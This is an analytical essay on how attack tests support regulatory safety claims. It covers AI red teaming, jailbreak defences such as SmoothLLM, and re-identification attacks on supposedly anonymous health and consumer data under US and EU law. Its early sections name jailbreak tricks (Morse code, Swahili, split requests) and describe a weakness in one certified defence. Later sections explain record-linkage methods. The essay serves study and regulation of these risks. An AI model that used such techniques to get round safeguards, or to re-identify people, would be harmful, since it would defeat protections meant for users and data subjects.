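# Attack results as evidence for regulatory safety claims, from anonymisation law to AI safety rules

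## Safety claims and attack tests

A compliance claim is a statement to a regulator that a product or dataset meets a legal requirement. A hospital makes one when it tells a data protection authority that a set of patient records is anonymous. An AI developer makes one when it tells a regulator that its model will not give serious help with a weapon. EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so the hospital can share its records freely if they are anonymous, but sharing them exposes its patients if the claim is wrong.

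Both claims are about what an adversary can do. The records are anonymous if nobody can realistically work out which patient a record is about (re-identification). The model's protections are adequate if people who try to misuse it mostly fail. An inspector can learn little about either claim by reading the file or chatting with the model in good faith, because the claims concern people who will try hard to identify patients or misuse the model.

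An attack test is a deliberate attempt to break a claimed protection to learn whether it holds. Attack testing of AI systems is usually called red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system behave harmfully. They attack its safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the system from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are inside the model, such as training that teaches it to refuse. Others are around it, such as a filter that scans answers before the user sees them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who get past safeguards by putting a request into Morse code or Swahili, or by splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Many leading models now resist most of these tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones.

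No test can cover every attack, so each one relies on an attacker model, a set of stated assumptions about an attacker's skill, resources, knowledge and access. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) list attackers who may be relevant depending on the case, including rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. A neighbour may know which week a patient was in hospital but have no way to get the file, while an intelligence agency may have the file, the computing power and little to fear from the law. Similarly, a safeguard that stops a novice typing into the AI model's chat window may do nothing against an expert who has downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can retrain it.

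A test result establishes a claim only with reasoning that connects the two. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, an article on how engineers justify trust in software, calls this reasoning the argument and counts its assumptions and conditions as part of it. In AI, the reasoning is often set out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anonymisation has no settled equivalent. The EDPB asks organisations to document how they tested a supposedly anonymous dataset, but Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that its draft gives no guidance on how to design such a test or interpret its result.

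### Success and failure weigh differently

Observation can show that a system is insecure, but it cannot show that an arbitrary system is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, calls this an inherent asymmetry in computer security. To call a system secure is to claim that every attack within some range fails. One successful attack refutes that claim, but failed attacks cannot prove it, because an untried attack might succeed. *SoK* (2024), a paper on guarantees in software security, similarly describes security as a universal claim that no amount of favourable evidence can confirm.

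The hospital's claim covers every attack and every patient. Under the EDPB draft, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. Suppose the file holds 10,000 patients. A tester who identifies one of them by realistic means disproves the claim. If the tester instead tries one method on 200 patients and identifies none, the result is evidence only about that method and those 200. A patient who is easier to identify, such as one with a rare disease and an unusual postcode, may be among the other 9,800.

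Brännvall and colleagues list possible explanations for a failed attack. The data may be well protected, the attack may be too weak to find an existing weakness, or the test may miss the weakness for another reason, such as covering too few records or reporting only an average. The result looks the same in each case.

A successful attack is evidence against a safety claim only if the success is real. If a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, running it on 1,000 records will produce about one flag even when there is nothing to find. Testers of AI models face a similar problem when a model gives a fluent but wrong answer to a question about weapons, because someone has to decide whether the answer counts as serious help.

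The asymmetry also has a limit, because some claims are about rates. A single successful attack does not refute the claim that people who try to misuse the model mostly fail. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much each outcome should count for such a claim. The example uses 520 harmful prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench, and compares two possible rates of harmful answers, 1% and 0.5%. The probability of a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one is (0.99/0.995)^520, or about 0.07. A clean result therefore favours the lower rate by roughly 14 to 1. One harmful answer also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, since a 1% rate would produce around five on average. Kaur presents this as a case where a clean result is stronger evidence than an observed failure.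 The arithmetic is right, but both results in this example are evidence for the lower rate.

For rarer harms, a clean result is weaker evidence than a harmful answer. When comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, while one harmful answer favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1. With 520 prompts, the two outcomes carry equal weight when the higher rate is roughly 1 in 750 and the lower is half that. At 1 in 100,000, a clean result provides almost no evidence. If the claim is that the model cannot produce a certain output at all, a reproduced example almost settles the question, while a clean result barely supports the claim, however many prompts were tested. A regulator who reads "the model will not give serious help with a weapon" therefore needs to know whether the developer means never or rarely.

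### Formal, empirical and indirect evidence

In their work on anonymity, Brännvall and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence, one of which is attack tests. Their scheme also applies to AI safeguards, but with one large gap.

Formal evidence is a proof that a weakness stays below a stated limit, whatever the attacker knows or tries. For data, the standard example is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a release. A statistics office can add random noise to its regional counts and state the limit when it publishes them.

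There is no good example of a formal guarantee for AI safeguards. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, judge that current proof-based methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most capable AI systems behave. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, argue that developers should have to show regulators that risks stay below set thresholds, and also find few formal guarantees to draw on.

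The closest attempts at a guarantee still fall far short. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, scrambles random characters in each, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. Some jailbreaks (prompts built to get past safeguards) depend on an exact string of characters, and scrambling tends to break them. SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumes that changing some number of characters, k, always breaks them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption on two small models and found that attack success tapered off without reaching zero. In one of their fitted curves, about 10% of attacks still worked after ten characters were changed. Their replacement guarantee allows for a small share of surviving attacks, but the user has to estimate that share by running attacks, so the guarantee is subject to the limits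 of that test.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly hide a random part of the user's prompt, have the model decide each time whether to refuse, and take the majority verdict. They guarantee that this verdict will not flip if the attacker changes no more than a certain number of tokens (words or pieces of words), because enough of the samples will not contain the changed tokens. The condition they give for this guarantee looks too weak. When half the samples contain a changed token, it certifies any majority, however small, but an attacker who can influence half the votes can overturn a majority of 51%. Even a corrected version would cover only small edits to a given prompt, not a request that the attacker writes afresh, in another language or in pieces. It would also guarantee only that the verdict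 stays the same, so a model that would have complied with the original prompt would still comply after the edits.

Empirical evidence comes from attack tests. A common test for data is membership inference. The tester mixes records that went into a released table or model with records that did not, then runs an attack that guesses which are which. Guesses that beat chance show that the release depends on individual people's data, which Brännvall and colleagues call leakage. To test a safeguard, the tester gives the model a set of harmful prompts such as AdvBench, often in the form of jailbreaks, and counts the harmful answers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the tester counts as successful. Cheng and colleagues report that their defence cut this rate from 84.2% to 1.2% for one family of automated attacks on Meta's Llama-3 model. These figures apply only to that family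 of attacks. As Kaur stresses, a measured harm rate depends on how testers elicit answers, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model, so it can change even when the model does not.

Indirect evidence is documentation of how something was built, along with other signs of risk that don't measure it directly. Suppose the hospital releases a simple statistical model instead of the records. The model has a handful of coefficients fitted to several thousand patients, and its predictions are about as accurate for new patients as for those used to fit it. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised any individual patient, although no one has tested this with an attack. Authorities use such evidence. Findata, which oversees the secondary use of health data in Finland, has applicants fill in a questionnaire before a model may leave a secure environment, and attack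 testing is one question among many.

The counterpart for a safeguard would be a developer's record that it filtered virology papers out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues find that filtering works against some unwanted capabilities, but they also report that filters make errors and that researchers do not yet fully understand how training data produces a model's capabilities. The record is therefore a reason to expect the model to give less dangerous help, but it does not show how large the reduction is.

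Wasil and colleagues sort evidence another way, by whether it comes from a model's outputs, its internals or its training process. This helps a developer assemble a file of evidence, but it groups proofs about a model's internals with experiments on them, and a regulator needs to keep those apart. A proof gives an upper bound on a weakness, while a sound attack test gives a lower bound, because the weakness is at least as large as what the attack found. A regulator can have both bounds for a differentially private release, but at present only the lower bound for an AI safeguard.

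### The parts of an attack-based claim

A compliance claim based on attack tests has six parts. The table gives each part for the two examples, using invented but typical details.

| Part | Hospital dataset | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Property claimed | Nobody can identify any patient from the records | The model does not give serious help with a weapon |
| Assumed attacker | A researcher at the institute that receives the file, with public records to hand | A novice with a chat account and a month to spare |
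| Test | Try to match a sample of records to named people | Put harmful requests and known jailbreaks to the model |
| Inference | From "no matches in the sample" to "no patient is at real risk" | From "few harmful answers" to "misuse mostly fails" |
| Lifetime | Until better matching methods or new public data appear | Until a new jailbreak appears or the developer changes the model |
| Tester | The hospital, a contractor or an authority | The developer, a contractor or a government institute |

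A careful test can still support a bad claim if the other rows are wrong. For example, matching records against public sources is weak evidence of whether a colleague who knows the patient's dates of admission could identify the patient, and a month of novice attempts is weak evidence of what experts could do.

Brännvall and colleagues distinguish a re-identification test's method from its measurement. The method is the procedure, including its attack and assumptions, and people can check it in advance on cases where they already know the answer. The measurement is the result of applying the method to a particular dataset or model. Regulators of diagnostic devices require an advance check of the method before anyone relies on a result, and Brännvall and colleagues want the same for re-identification tests. Without it, a regulator who receives a report of "no matches" cannot tell whether the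 method would have found a match if there were one.

Lifetime matters because attackers improve while the target often stays the same. The EDPB draft says that the likelihood of re-identification typically rises over time, as techniques advance and more outside information becomes available, and that anonymous data can become personal data again. A hospital cannot recall records it has published, and a developer cannot recall published model weights. A developer that runs its model as an online service can tighten the filters after a new jailbreak comes out.

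The party making a safety claim usually wants the attack to fail. Brännvall and colleagues see a conflict of interest when a provider picks its own tests, and recommend that whoever runs them be independent of the release decision. Casper and Mindermann observe that limited access and transparency often constrain methods for checking AI systems, including red teaming. Outside testers, who have the least reason to go easy on a model, may therefore be the least able to attack it thoroughly.

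## Lists of identifiers and the attacks that challenged them

Instead of judging attack tests, regulators can list the details that an organisation must remove and treat the data as anonymous once they are gone. US health privacy law offers this option, and one famous attack strongly influenced its list. Later attacks raised the question of whether any list could be enough.

### The two routes in US health law

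The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits how US hospitals, insurers and their contractors may use patient records. It does not restrict "de-identified" records, the US term for roughly what EU law calls anonymous data. The rule's text, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, gives two ways to de-identify. (The eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations.)

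Under the first route, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, licence plates, fingerprints and full-face photographs. It keeps only the year from dates about the patient and puts all ages over 89 into one category. It cuts five-digit ZIP codes (US postcodes) to their first three digits, or replaces those digits with 000 if the area those digits cover has 20,000 people or fewer. The last kind of identifier covers any other unique number, characteristic or code.

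The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS, the US health department, gives the example of a record listing the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. A hospital that knows the record contains this cannot rely on having removed the other identifiers.

The second route, Expert Determination, requires a person with suitable statistical knowledge to assess the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or together with other reasonably available information. The expert must find that this risk is "very small" and document the analysis. This description of risk is a rough attacker model, but the rule does not require anyone to attempt re-identification. HHS sets no number for "very small" and prescribes no method. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because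 techniques and outside data change, but the rule does not require one.

A list gives certainty at low cost. A hospital can apply most of Safe Harbor without hiring a statistician, and it knows before the release whether it complies. An inspector can check much of the work by reading the column headings. (Doctors' free-text notes are harder, since names and dates can turn up anywhere in them.)

The drawback of a list of identifiers is that compliance depends very little on whether an attack would succeed. HHS says that a hospital does not have "actual knowledge" merely because it has read published studies on re-identification, since it need not assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. The hospital's claim of compliance can therefore stand even after a successful attack on similar data elsewhere.

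### Linking records to names

HHS gives three conditions for linking a record to a person. The record must be distinctive, some other source must hold names, and the attacker needs a way to relate the two. Suppose a hospital removes only names and addresses, and releases these invented records:

| Record | ZIP code | Birth date | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55501 | 14 March 1961 | F | Diabetes |
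| 2 | 55501 | 2 July 1978 | M | Depression |
| 3 | 55502 | 30 November 1990 | F | Asthma |
| 4 | 55502 | 9 May 2012 | M | Broken arm |

The attacker buys the local voter roll, which includes these entries:

| Name | ZIP code | Birth date | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Reyes | 55501 | 14 March 1961 | F |
| Paul Stone | 55501 | 2 July 1978 | M |
| Mark Webb | 55501 | 2 July 1978 | M |
| Clara Dunn | 55502 | 30 November 1990 | F |
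| Joan Hill | 55509 | 8 June 1990 | F |

For each record, the attacker looks for voters with the same ZIP code, birth date and sex. Record 1 matches only Ann Reyes, so the attacker concludes that she has diabetes. Record 2 matches two men, so the attacker has a 50% chance of picking the right one unless they know more about one of them. Record 4 belongs to a child, who is not on the voter roll.

Record 3 matches only Clara Dunn on the voter roll. But the actual patient could be another woman in 55502 who was born on the same day and never registered to vote. The match would then be wrong, but it would look just as successful as the one for record 1, and the attacker could not discover the error from the roll.

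Under Safe Harbor, record 3 would show only the three-digit ZIP code 555, the birth year 1990 and the sex F. It would match Joan Hill as well as Clara Dunn, and probably hundreds of other women on a full roll. HHS cites estimates that the combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over half of US residents, while the combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04%. Safe Harbor's list works very well against this attacker, but it leaves the diagnosis in the record, and a different attacker might start from that.

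### Weld, AOL and Netflix

In the 1990s the Massachusetts agency that insured state employees gave researchers their hospital data with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, looked for the record of the governor, William Weld. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) quotes the usual account, which comes from the law professor Paul Ohm. In that account, Sweeney paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, where Weld lived. Six people in the city shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. This identified Weld's health records, and she sent them to his office.

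HHS relied on Sweeney's attack when it wrote the Privacy Rule's limits on dates and ZIP codes. Its 1999 proposal cited her finding that birth date and nine-digit ZIP code could identify 97% of the people on the Cambridge list. When critics objected that Safe Harbor was too strict, HHS answered in 2000 that it still found her study convincing.

Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, doubts that the attack proved what people thought it did. The roll held 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000, so an unregistered man could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. Going by the roll alone, Barth-Jones puts the chance that the match was correct at 62% to 66%. That looks too low, because the calculation counts all 150 to 175 men of Weld's age in the ZIP code, including the registered men whom the roll had already ruled out. If about 35% of adults were missing from the roll, as Barth-Jones estimates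 for the city, only 50 to 60 of these men were unregistered, and the chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday is roughly 85%.

Even so, 85% is not certainty, and Barth-Jones has a better argument that the case was untypical. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported his hospital, tests and diagnosis. Anyone with the data could have used those reports to find his record without the voter roll. That would be a second kind of attack, which starts from news stories.

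In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of about 657,000 users, with a number in place of each user name. Reporters from the *New York Times* identified one of the users. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) points out that her queries included her town and her name. AOL had replaced the user names but left identifiers in the text of the queries. Because each user kept the same number, anyone who identified a user from one query could link that user to all their other queries.

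Netflix released a dataset the same year for a $1 million contest to improve its film recommendations. It held about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, and each subscriber's record listed only films, ratings and dates. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) presented an algorithm that scores how well each record matches the little an attacker might know about a subscriber. The algorithm gives more weight to rarely rated films and declares a match only if the best record scores well above the second best.

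The researchers simulated the attacker's knowledge by taking a few ratings from a record in the dataset and adding errors to them. With eight ratings, two of which could be entirely wrong, and dates off by up to 14 days, the algorithm identified 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to identify 68%. When the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the attack again, the algorithm usually reported correctly that the record was missing.

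They also tested the attack on real people, using public ratings from a few dozen users of the film site IMDb. Two of these users matched Netflix records, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next candidate, but nobody confirmed the two identities. The simulation is good evidence of how little an attacker needs to know, while the IMDb trial shows only that some people had published that much about themselves.

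The Netflix attack is stronger evidence against lists of identifiers than the other two attacks. No single film identifies a subscriber, but a few together do, and those few differ from one subscriber to the next, so a rule-writer cannot say in advance which columns to remove.

### The dispute over whether de-identification works

Ohm concluded more generally in "Broken Promises of Privacy" (2010) that computer scientists can re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data with "astonishing ease", so laws should stop treating the removal of identifiers as a reason to leave data unprotected. Altman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *A principled approach to defining anonymization*, cite the article for the view that law should abandon the concept of anonymisation.

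El Emam and colleagues screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks that had re-identified real people. The attackers identified 26% of records on average, or 34% in health data, though the margin of error on the health figure ran from 0 to 74%. Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that met a recognised standard, and both produced very few confirmed matches. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to say whether de-identification works.

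That conclusion is fair, but the averages mean very little. The review left out every attack that identified nobody, so it cannot show how often attacks fail. It also counts the identification of Weld as one success among 135,000 patients, although Sweeney was looking only for him. In another case, an expert witness identified 18 of 20 people in a cancer registry. Averaging such cases does not estimate anyone's risk. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues also disclosed in a *Correction* (2015) that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company.

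The review sets the Netflix case aside partly because the data contained dates and so would have failed Safe Harbor. Removing the dates would not have prevented re-identification. Narayanan and Shmatikov report that an attacker without dates who knew six of eight films outside the 500 most rated could still identify 84% of subscribers.

Only one health dataset in the review met a standard, and it came from a test that HHS commissioned. According to Barth-Jones, a team of statisticians took about 15,000 Safe Harbor records of Hispanic patients from one hospital system and tried to match them to commercial data. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* describes the commercial data as a marketing dataset of 30,000 records and puts the number of suspected matches at 20. The hospital system checked these matches and found that two were correct.

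Two of the 15,000 patients were correctly identified, or 0.013%. There were 20 matches, so an intruder who acted on one would have been right 10% of the time. Barth-Jones adds that the risk would probably have stayed below 0.22%, or about 33 patients, even on the most cautious assumptions about what the intruder knew. This test is better than most because somebody could check the matches, but it covers only one kind of attacker, who holds a marketing file and knows nothing about anyone's illness.

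Attackers who start from news stories succeed much more often. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney matched 35 of 81 news reports of hospital visits in Washington State (43%) to records in the state's public hospital data. *Risks to Patient Privacy* used the same method and reports match rates of 28.3% in Maine and 34% in Vermont. Cutting the data down to the Safe Harbor standard lowered those rates to 3.2% and 10.6%. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, an attack on an environmental health study named 8 of 32 participants using data that gave only the year of each birth date, which Safe Harbor allows.

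These rates are consistent with the 0.013%. The news-based rates are shares of people whose hospital visits were reported in newspapers, and most patients' visits are not. But for someone whose car crash was in the local news, the HHS figure is the wrong one to use.

In 2014, Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, and Daniel Castro, of the think tank ITIF, published a report arguing that de-identification works. Narayanan and Felten (2014), in *No silver bullet*, replied that there was no evidence that it works, either in theory or in practice. They also called attempts to measure its effectiveness unscientific, because these assume unrealistically limited attackers and so create a false sense of security. Two days later, in ITIF's *Meet the New "De-Identification Deniers"* (2014), Castro compared Narayanan and Felten to Lord Kelvin, who had declared heavier-than-air flight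 impossible. El Emam and Arbuckle, in *De-Identification*, protested that nobody had called de-identification a silver bullet.

Much of this disagreement is about who has to prove what. Narayanan and Felten treat a method as unsupported until someone shows that it holds against attackers in general. Their opponents ask whether the risk is low enough to justify the benefits of sharing data. Narayanan and Felten's claim that there is "no evidence in practice" goes too far, since the HHS test is some evidence, but their complaint about limited attackers holds up better. Under the same standard, the re-identification rate was 0.013% in one test and 10.6% in another, and the tests differed mainly in what the attacker knew and whom the attacker was looking for.

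For some years after these attacks, defenders of de-identification could still argue that nobody had broken data de-identified by experts under a strict law. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, set out to break such a dataset, which covered 476,532 students of online courses that Harvard and MIT ran on the platform EdX. University experts had prepared it to comply with US education privacy law, using k-anonymity with k = 5. This means that every record matches at least four others on the quasi-identifiers, the details an outsider might know.

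The experts applied this separately to 17 sets of details, such as a student's gender, birth year, country and forum posts in one course. Cohen combined the sets and found that 7.1% of students were unique. The experts had also left course certificates out of the quasi-identifiers, although people post them on LinkedIn. Cohen paid $119.95 for a month of LinkedIn's recruiter service, searched for 135 of the most exposed students and identified three, with an estimated confidence of 90% to 95%. Each had failed to complete a course. Harvard and MIT replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one.

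Cohen also attacked k-anonymity in theory. Suppose a program hides values only when it must to make records look alike, and it has hidden the "rich or not rich" entry in two records. If the two entries had been the same, the program would have left them alone, so one person is rich and the other is not. Cohen proves that an attacker can use this kind of reasoning to recover a large share of the hidden values in some datasets, even when the publisher treats every column as a quasi-identifier. The proofs use specially constructed data, and Cohen knows of no common software that hides as little as they require, so the result is a warning about the method more than a demonstrated danger.

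The EdX result refutes the claim that expert work under a strict law had never failed. It does not bear on Safe Harbor, which was not the standard used, and it does not show that most students were exposed. By Cohen's count, an employer with a job applicant's CV could single out the applicant and learn of a failed course for 333 students, or 0.07% of the dataset. Whether that is a failure depends on the law. The risk might pass as "very small" on average, but under the EDPB's draft guidelines the likelihood must be insignificant for every person, including those 333 students, for whom it was not.

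Defenders could still reply that the EdX experts must have done the job badly. Expert Determination requires the risk to be very small, so defenders can always take a successful attack as proof that it was not. But if every broken dataset counts as improperly de-identified, the claim that proper de-identification works is true by definition, and a regulator cannot use it to judge the next dataset.

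### How far regulators moved

The United States has not moved from checklists to attack tests. Safe Harbor was still law in July 2026, with all 18 identifiers, and the eCFR shows no amendment to that section since 2013. Expert Determination, the more flexible route, did not replace the list either, as both have been available since the original rule of 2000. Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* quotes Deven McGraw, then a senior HHS privacy official, as saying that the standards were never meant to bring the risk to zero.

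US consumer protection moved further away from lists of identifiers. TechFreedom, an advocacy group that thought the danger of re-identification was exaggerated, complained that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped distinguishing identifying data from other data because the agency believed re-identification was too easy.

EU law had no list of identifiers. As Altman and colleagues explain, it asks whether a person is identifiable, and official guidance from 2014 breaks that question into three kinds of attack: singling a person out, linking records about them, and inferring facts about them. But an organisation can apply this definition without running any attacks. The guidance also assessed techniques by name, and accepted that k-anonymity, properly used, prevents singling out. Cohen and other researchers later showed singling-out attacks on k-anonymous data. The EU had in effect written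 a short list of approved methods, which had some of the weaknesses of a list of identifiers. The UK regulator came closer to an attack test with its "motivated intruder", an imagined attacker whom organisations can ask someone to play.

Attack results have mostly changed the rules for later releases. HHS built Sweeney's findings into Safe Harbor, and Washington State tightened its release rules after her second attack. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, from April 2026, would in effect create a better-informed checklist by grading medical datasets on risk factors drawn largely from verified attacks.

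Using attacks this way keeps compliance cheap, but the lists are always tightened after the attack. A stricter list cannot protect patients whose data was released last year, because the hospital cannot recall the file. The evidence behind the lists is also ageing. A 2025 paper, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, still bases its account of attacks on health data largely on six attacks that El Emam and colleagues had found by 2011.

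## How data protection law describes the attacker

Under EU and UK data protection law, whether data is anonymous depends on who might try to identify the people in it and what those attackers could realistically do. The test comes from Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, of which the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. (Recitals are introductory passages that courts use to interpret the binding articles of an EU law.) An organisation must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the organisation or by another person, taking into account objective factors such as the cost of identification, the time it takes and the available technology.

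The EDPB defines identification as distinguishing a person from others in a way that makes it possible to treat that person differently, which does not require a name. An advertising company that follows someone's phone from site to site under a code number has identified the owner, even if it never learns the owner's name. A tester who counts only the records matched to names can therefore miss identifications that matter in law.

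Recital 26 does not specify the attacker's skills, budget or prior knowledge. The UK regulator defined a single hypothetical attacker to supply these details. In the EU, courts and regulators have added attackers case by case.

### The UK's motivated intruder

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, described an attacker it called the "motivated intruder" in its 2012 code of practice on anonymisation. This intruder starts without prior knowledge and wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and makes enquiries, such as questioning people who may know more. The 2012 code excluded specialist skills such as hacking, specialist equipment, and crimes such as burglary.

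A persistent local reporter would fit this description. Such a reporter could have carried out Sweeney's attack on Governor Weld's records, but arguably could not have devised the algorithm that Narayanan and Shmatikov wrote for the Netflix data.

The ICO's final guidance of March 2025 keeps the basic profile but relaxes the exclusions. Its chapter on attackers, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, tells organisations to consider whether stalkers, estranged partners, industrial spies or researchers might use specialist resources. The intruder may also commit crimes to get the data if it is valuable enough. Organisations should consider what the intruder already knows about the target. The list of obvious resources now includes AI chatbots alongside the electoral roll and newspaper archives. The ICO has marked the guidance as under review because of a data law passed in June 2025.

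The ICO considers doctors and financial advisers unlikely intruders where professional rules bind them to confidentiality, unless something such as money might tempt them to break those rules. It also disregards purely hypothetical methods and educated guesses. The intruder needs "a degree of certainty" that a record is about one person and not another, and a correct guess does not count as a disclosure. The ICO does not say how much certainty is enough, so it is unclear whether an intruder who has narrowed a record down to two men, with a 50% chance of being right about either, has made an identification or only a guess.

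The test assumes a motivated intruder, so an organisation cannot pass it by arguing that nobody would try to identify people in the data. The ICO gives the example of a supermarket's shopping histories, in which one customer often buys products for a health condition. Nobody has an obvious reason to look for that customer, but the ICO still expects the supermarket to assess the risk, because exposure could cause great embarrassment or anxiety.

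### Three kinds of attack and three court cases

Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques, the EU's first detailed guidance, described attacks more fully than attackers. In it, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, set out the risks of singling out, linkability and inference. An attacker can infer a fact about someone without singling them out. Suppose a file contains five men born in 1978 in one postcode area, and all five have depression. An attacker who knows that a certain man of that age and area is in the file learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his.

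The Working Party also took a strict view of who counted as a potential attacker. A copy of a dataset with the identifiers removed generally remained personal data for as long as the organisation kept the identifiable original. The EU's Court of Justice has since moved towards asking whether each holder of the data can identify the people in it.

*Breyer v Germany* (2016) concerned government websites that stored their visitors' IP addresses. The website operator could not identify visitors from their addresses alone, but the visitors' internet providers could. The court held that the addresses could be personal data for the operator because it had a legal way to obtain the provider's information, for instance after a cyberattack. It also held that a method of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification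 is insignificant in practice.

*OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release that the EU's anti-fraud office issued about a researcher without naming her. Press releases go to journalists, so the court considered what an investigative journalist could find out, not only what an average reader could. The court also observed that the law sets no conditions on who makes the identification.

*EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) made explicit that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. The court accepted that such comments can be personal data for the agency but anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way to identify who wrote them. For the data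 to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant, though it need not be zero.

The SRB still lost on whether it should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. That duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, when it knew who had written them, so it applied even if the comments were anonymous to Deloitte.

Whether data is personal cannot always be judged separately for each holder. According to the EDPB, a contractor that processes data on a hospital's behalf must treat it as personal data if the hospital can identify the patients. A holder that is reasonably likely to pass data on must also consider the recipient. If the holder cannot rule out that the recipient has realistic means of identifying people, the data is personal for the transfer and, indirectly, for the holder.

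### Who counts as an attacker under the EDPB draft

Paragraph 30 of the EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 lists the possible attackers mentioned earlier. Which of them an organisation must consider depends on the data and on who might receive it, directly or indirectly, including people who get it without permission.

The attackers on the list can also work together. A patient's friends may know a lot about the patient but have neither the file nor the technical skill to search it. The EDPB therefore asks how likely it is that different parties will combine their means in a "chain", with one supplying the file, another the knowledge and a third the skill. In its Example 7, a company finds that a technique would re-identify people in data it wants to share with a business partner. The partner could not carry out the technique itself but could easily hire someone who can, so the technique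 counts.

This makes a recipient's lack of expertise a poor defence. The EDPB adds that most documented techniques run on ordinary hardware in a reasonable time, and that AI agents will probably make them cheaper. It expects time and cost to matter mainly when an attacker must gather additional information from many places.

*It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) points out that keeping a dataset away from a person's relatives does not stop others from using the relatives' genetic information to identify that person.

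The EDPB warns organisations against relying on an attacker's "lack of motivation", because motives are hard to prove and can change, and someone may identify a person by accident or under outside pressure. However, it allows them to consider how far the value of the identified data would offset the attacker's cost and effort, and what risks the attacker would run. This readmits much of the reasoning about motive that the EDPB had excluded. For example, a hospital may not argue that a research institute has no interest in who the patients are, but it may argue that identifying them would take six months, could end the researchers' careers and would yield data of little value.

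The EDPB treats illegality as a barrier only for parties that the law effectively restrains, and it reads the court's statements about prohibited methods in that way. Because people generally obey the law, an organisation may start by assuming that they will, but evidence of a concrete risk can overturn that assumption. Such evidence includes weak enforcement, gains that outweigh the likely penalty, poorly protected data and earlier breaches in comparable situations.

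Example 8 in the draft applies this to a media company that wants to share data with a public authority. Anyone who combined the shared data with the originals on the company's servers could identify people. The authority obeys the law and will not break into the servers, so the data is anonymous for the authority. But the company's security is going out of date, and hackers beyond the reach of EU law have attacked similar firms. They might intercept the shared data too, so the data is not anonymous for them. The company decides to improve its security and then test the data again.

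A ban in a contract counts for less than a ban in law, because the parties can change the contract or ignore it. The EDPB accepts contracts only as a complement to technical measures, though its own practice may be looser. In May 2026, EDPB chair Talus (2026) sent the European Commission comments on its plan to make Google share search data with competing search engines. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the EDPB accepted anonymisation backed by contracts in this case, although it called the click data highly unique. Talus warned that the same measures might not be enough elsewhere and asked the Commission to monitor their effect closely. Close supervision might justify giving a contract more weight, but the Commission will not supervise most hospitals that share data under contract.

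The risk must be insignificant for every person, though the level of protection needed can differ from person to person. If even one person remains identifiable, the organisation must treat the whole file as personal data unless it handles the risky records separately.

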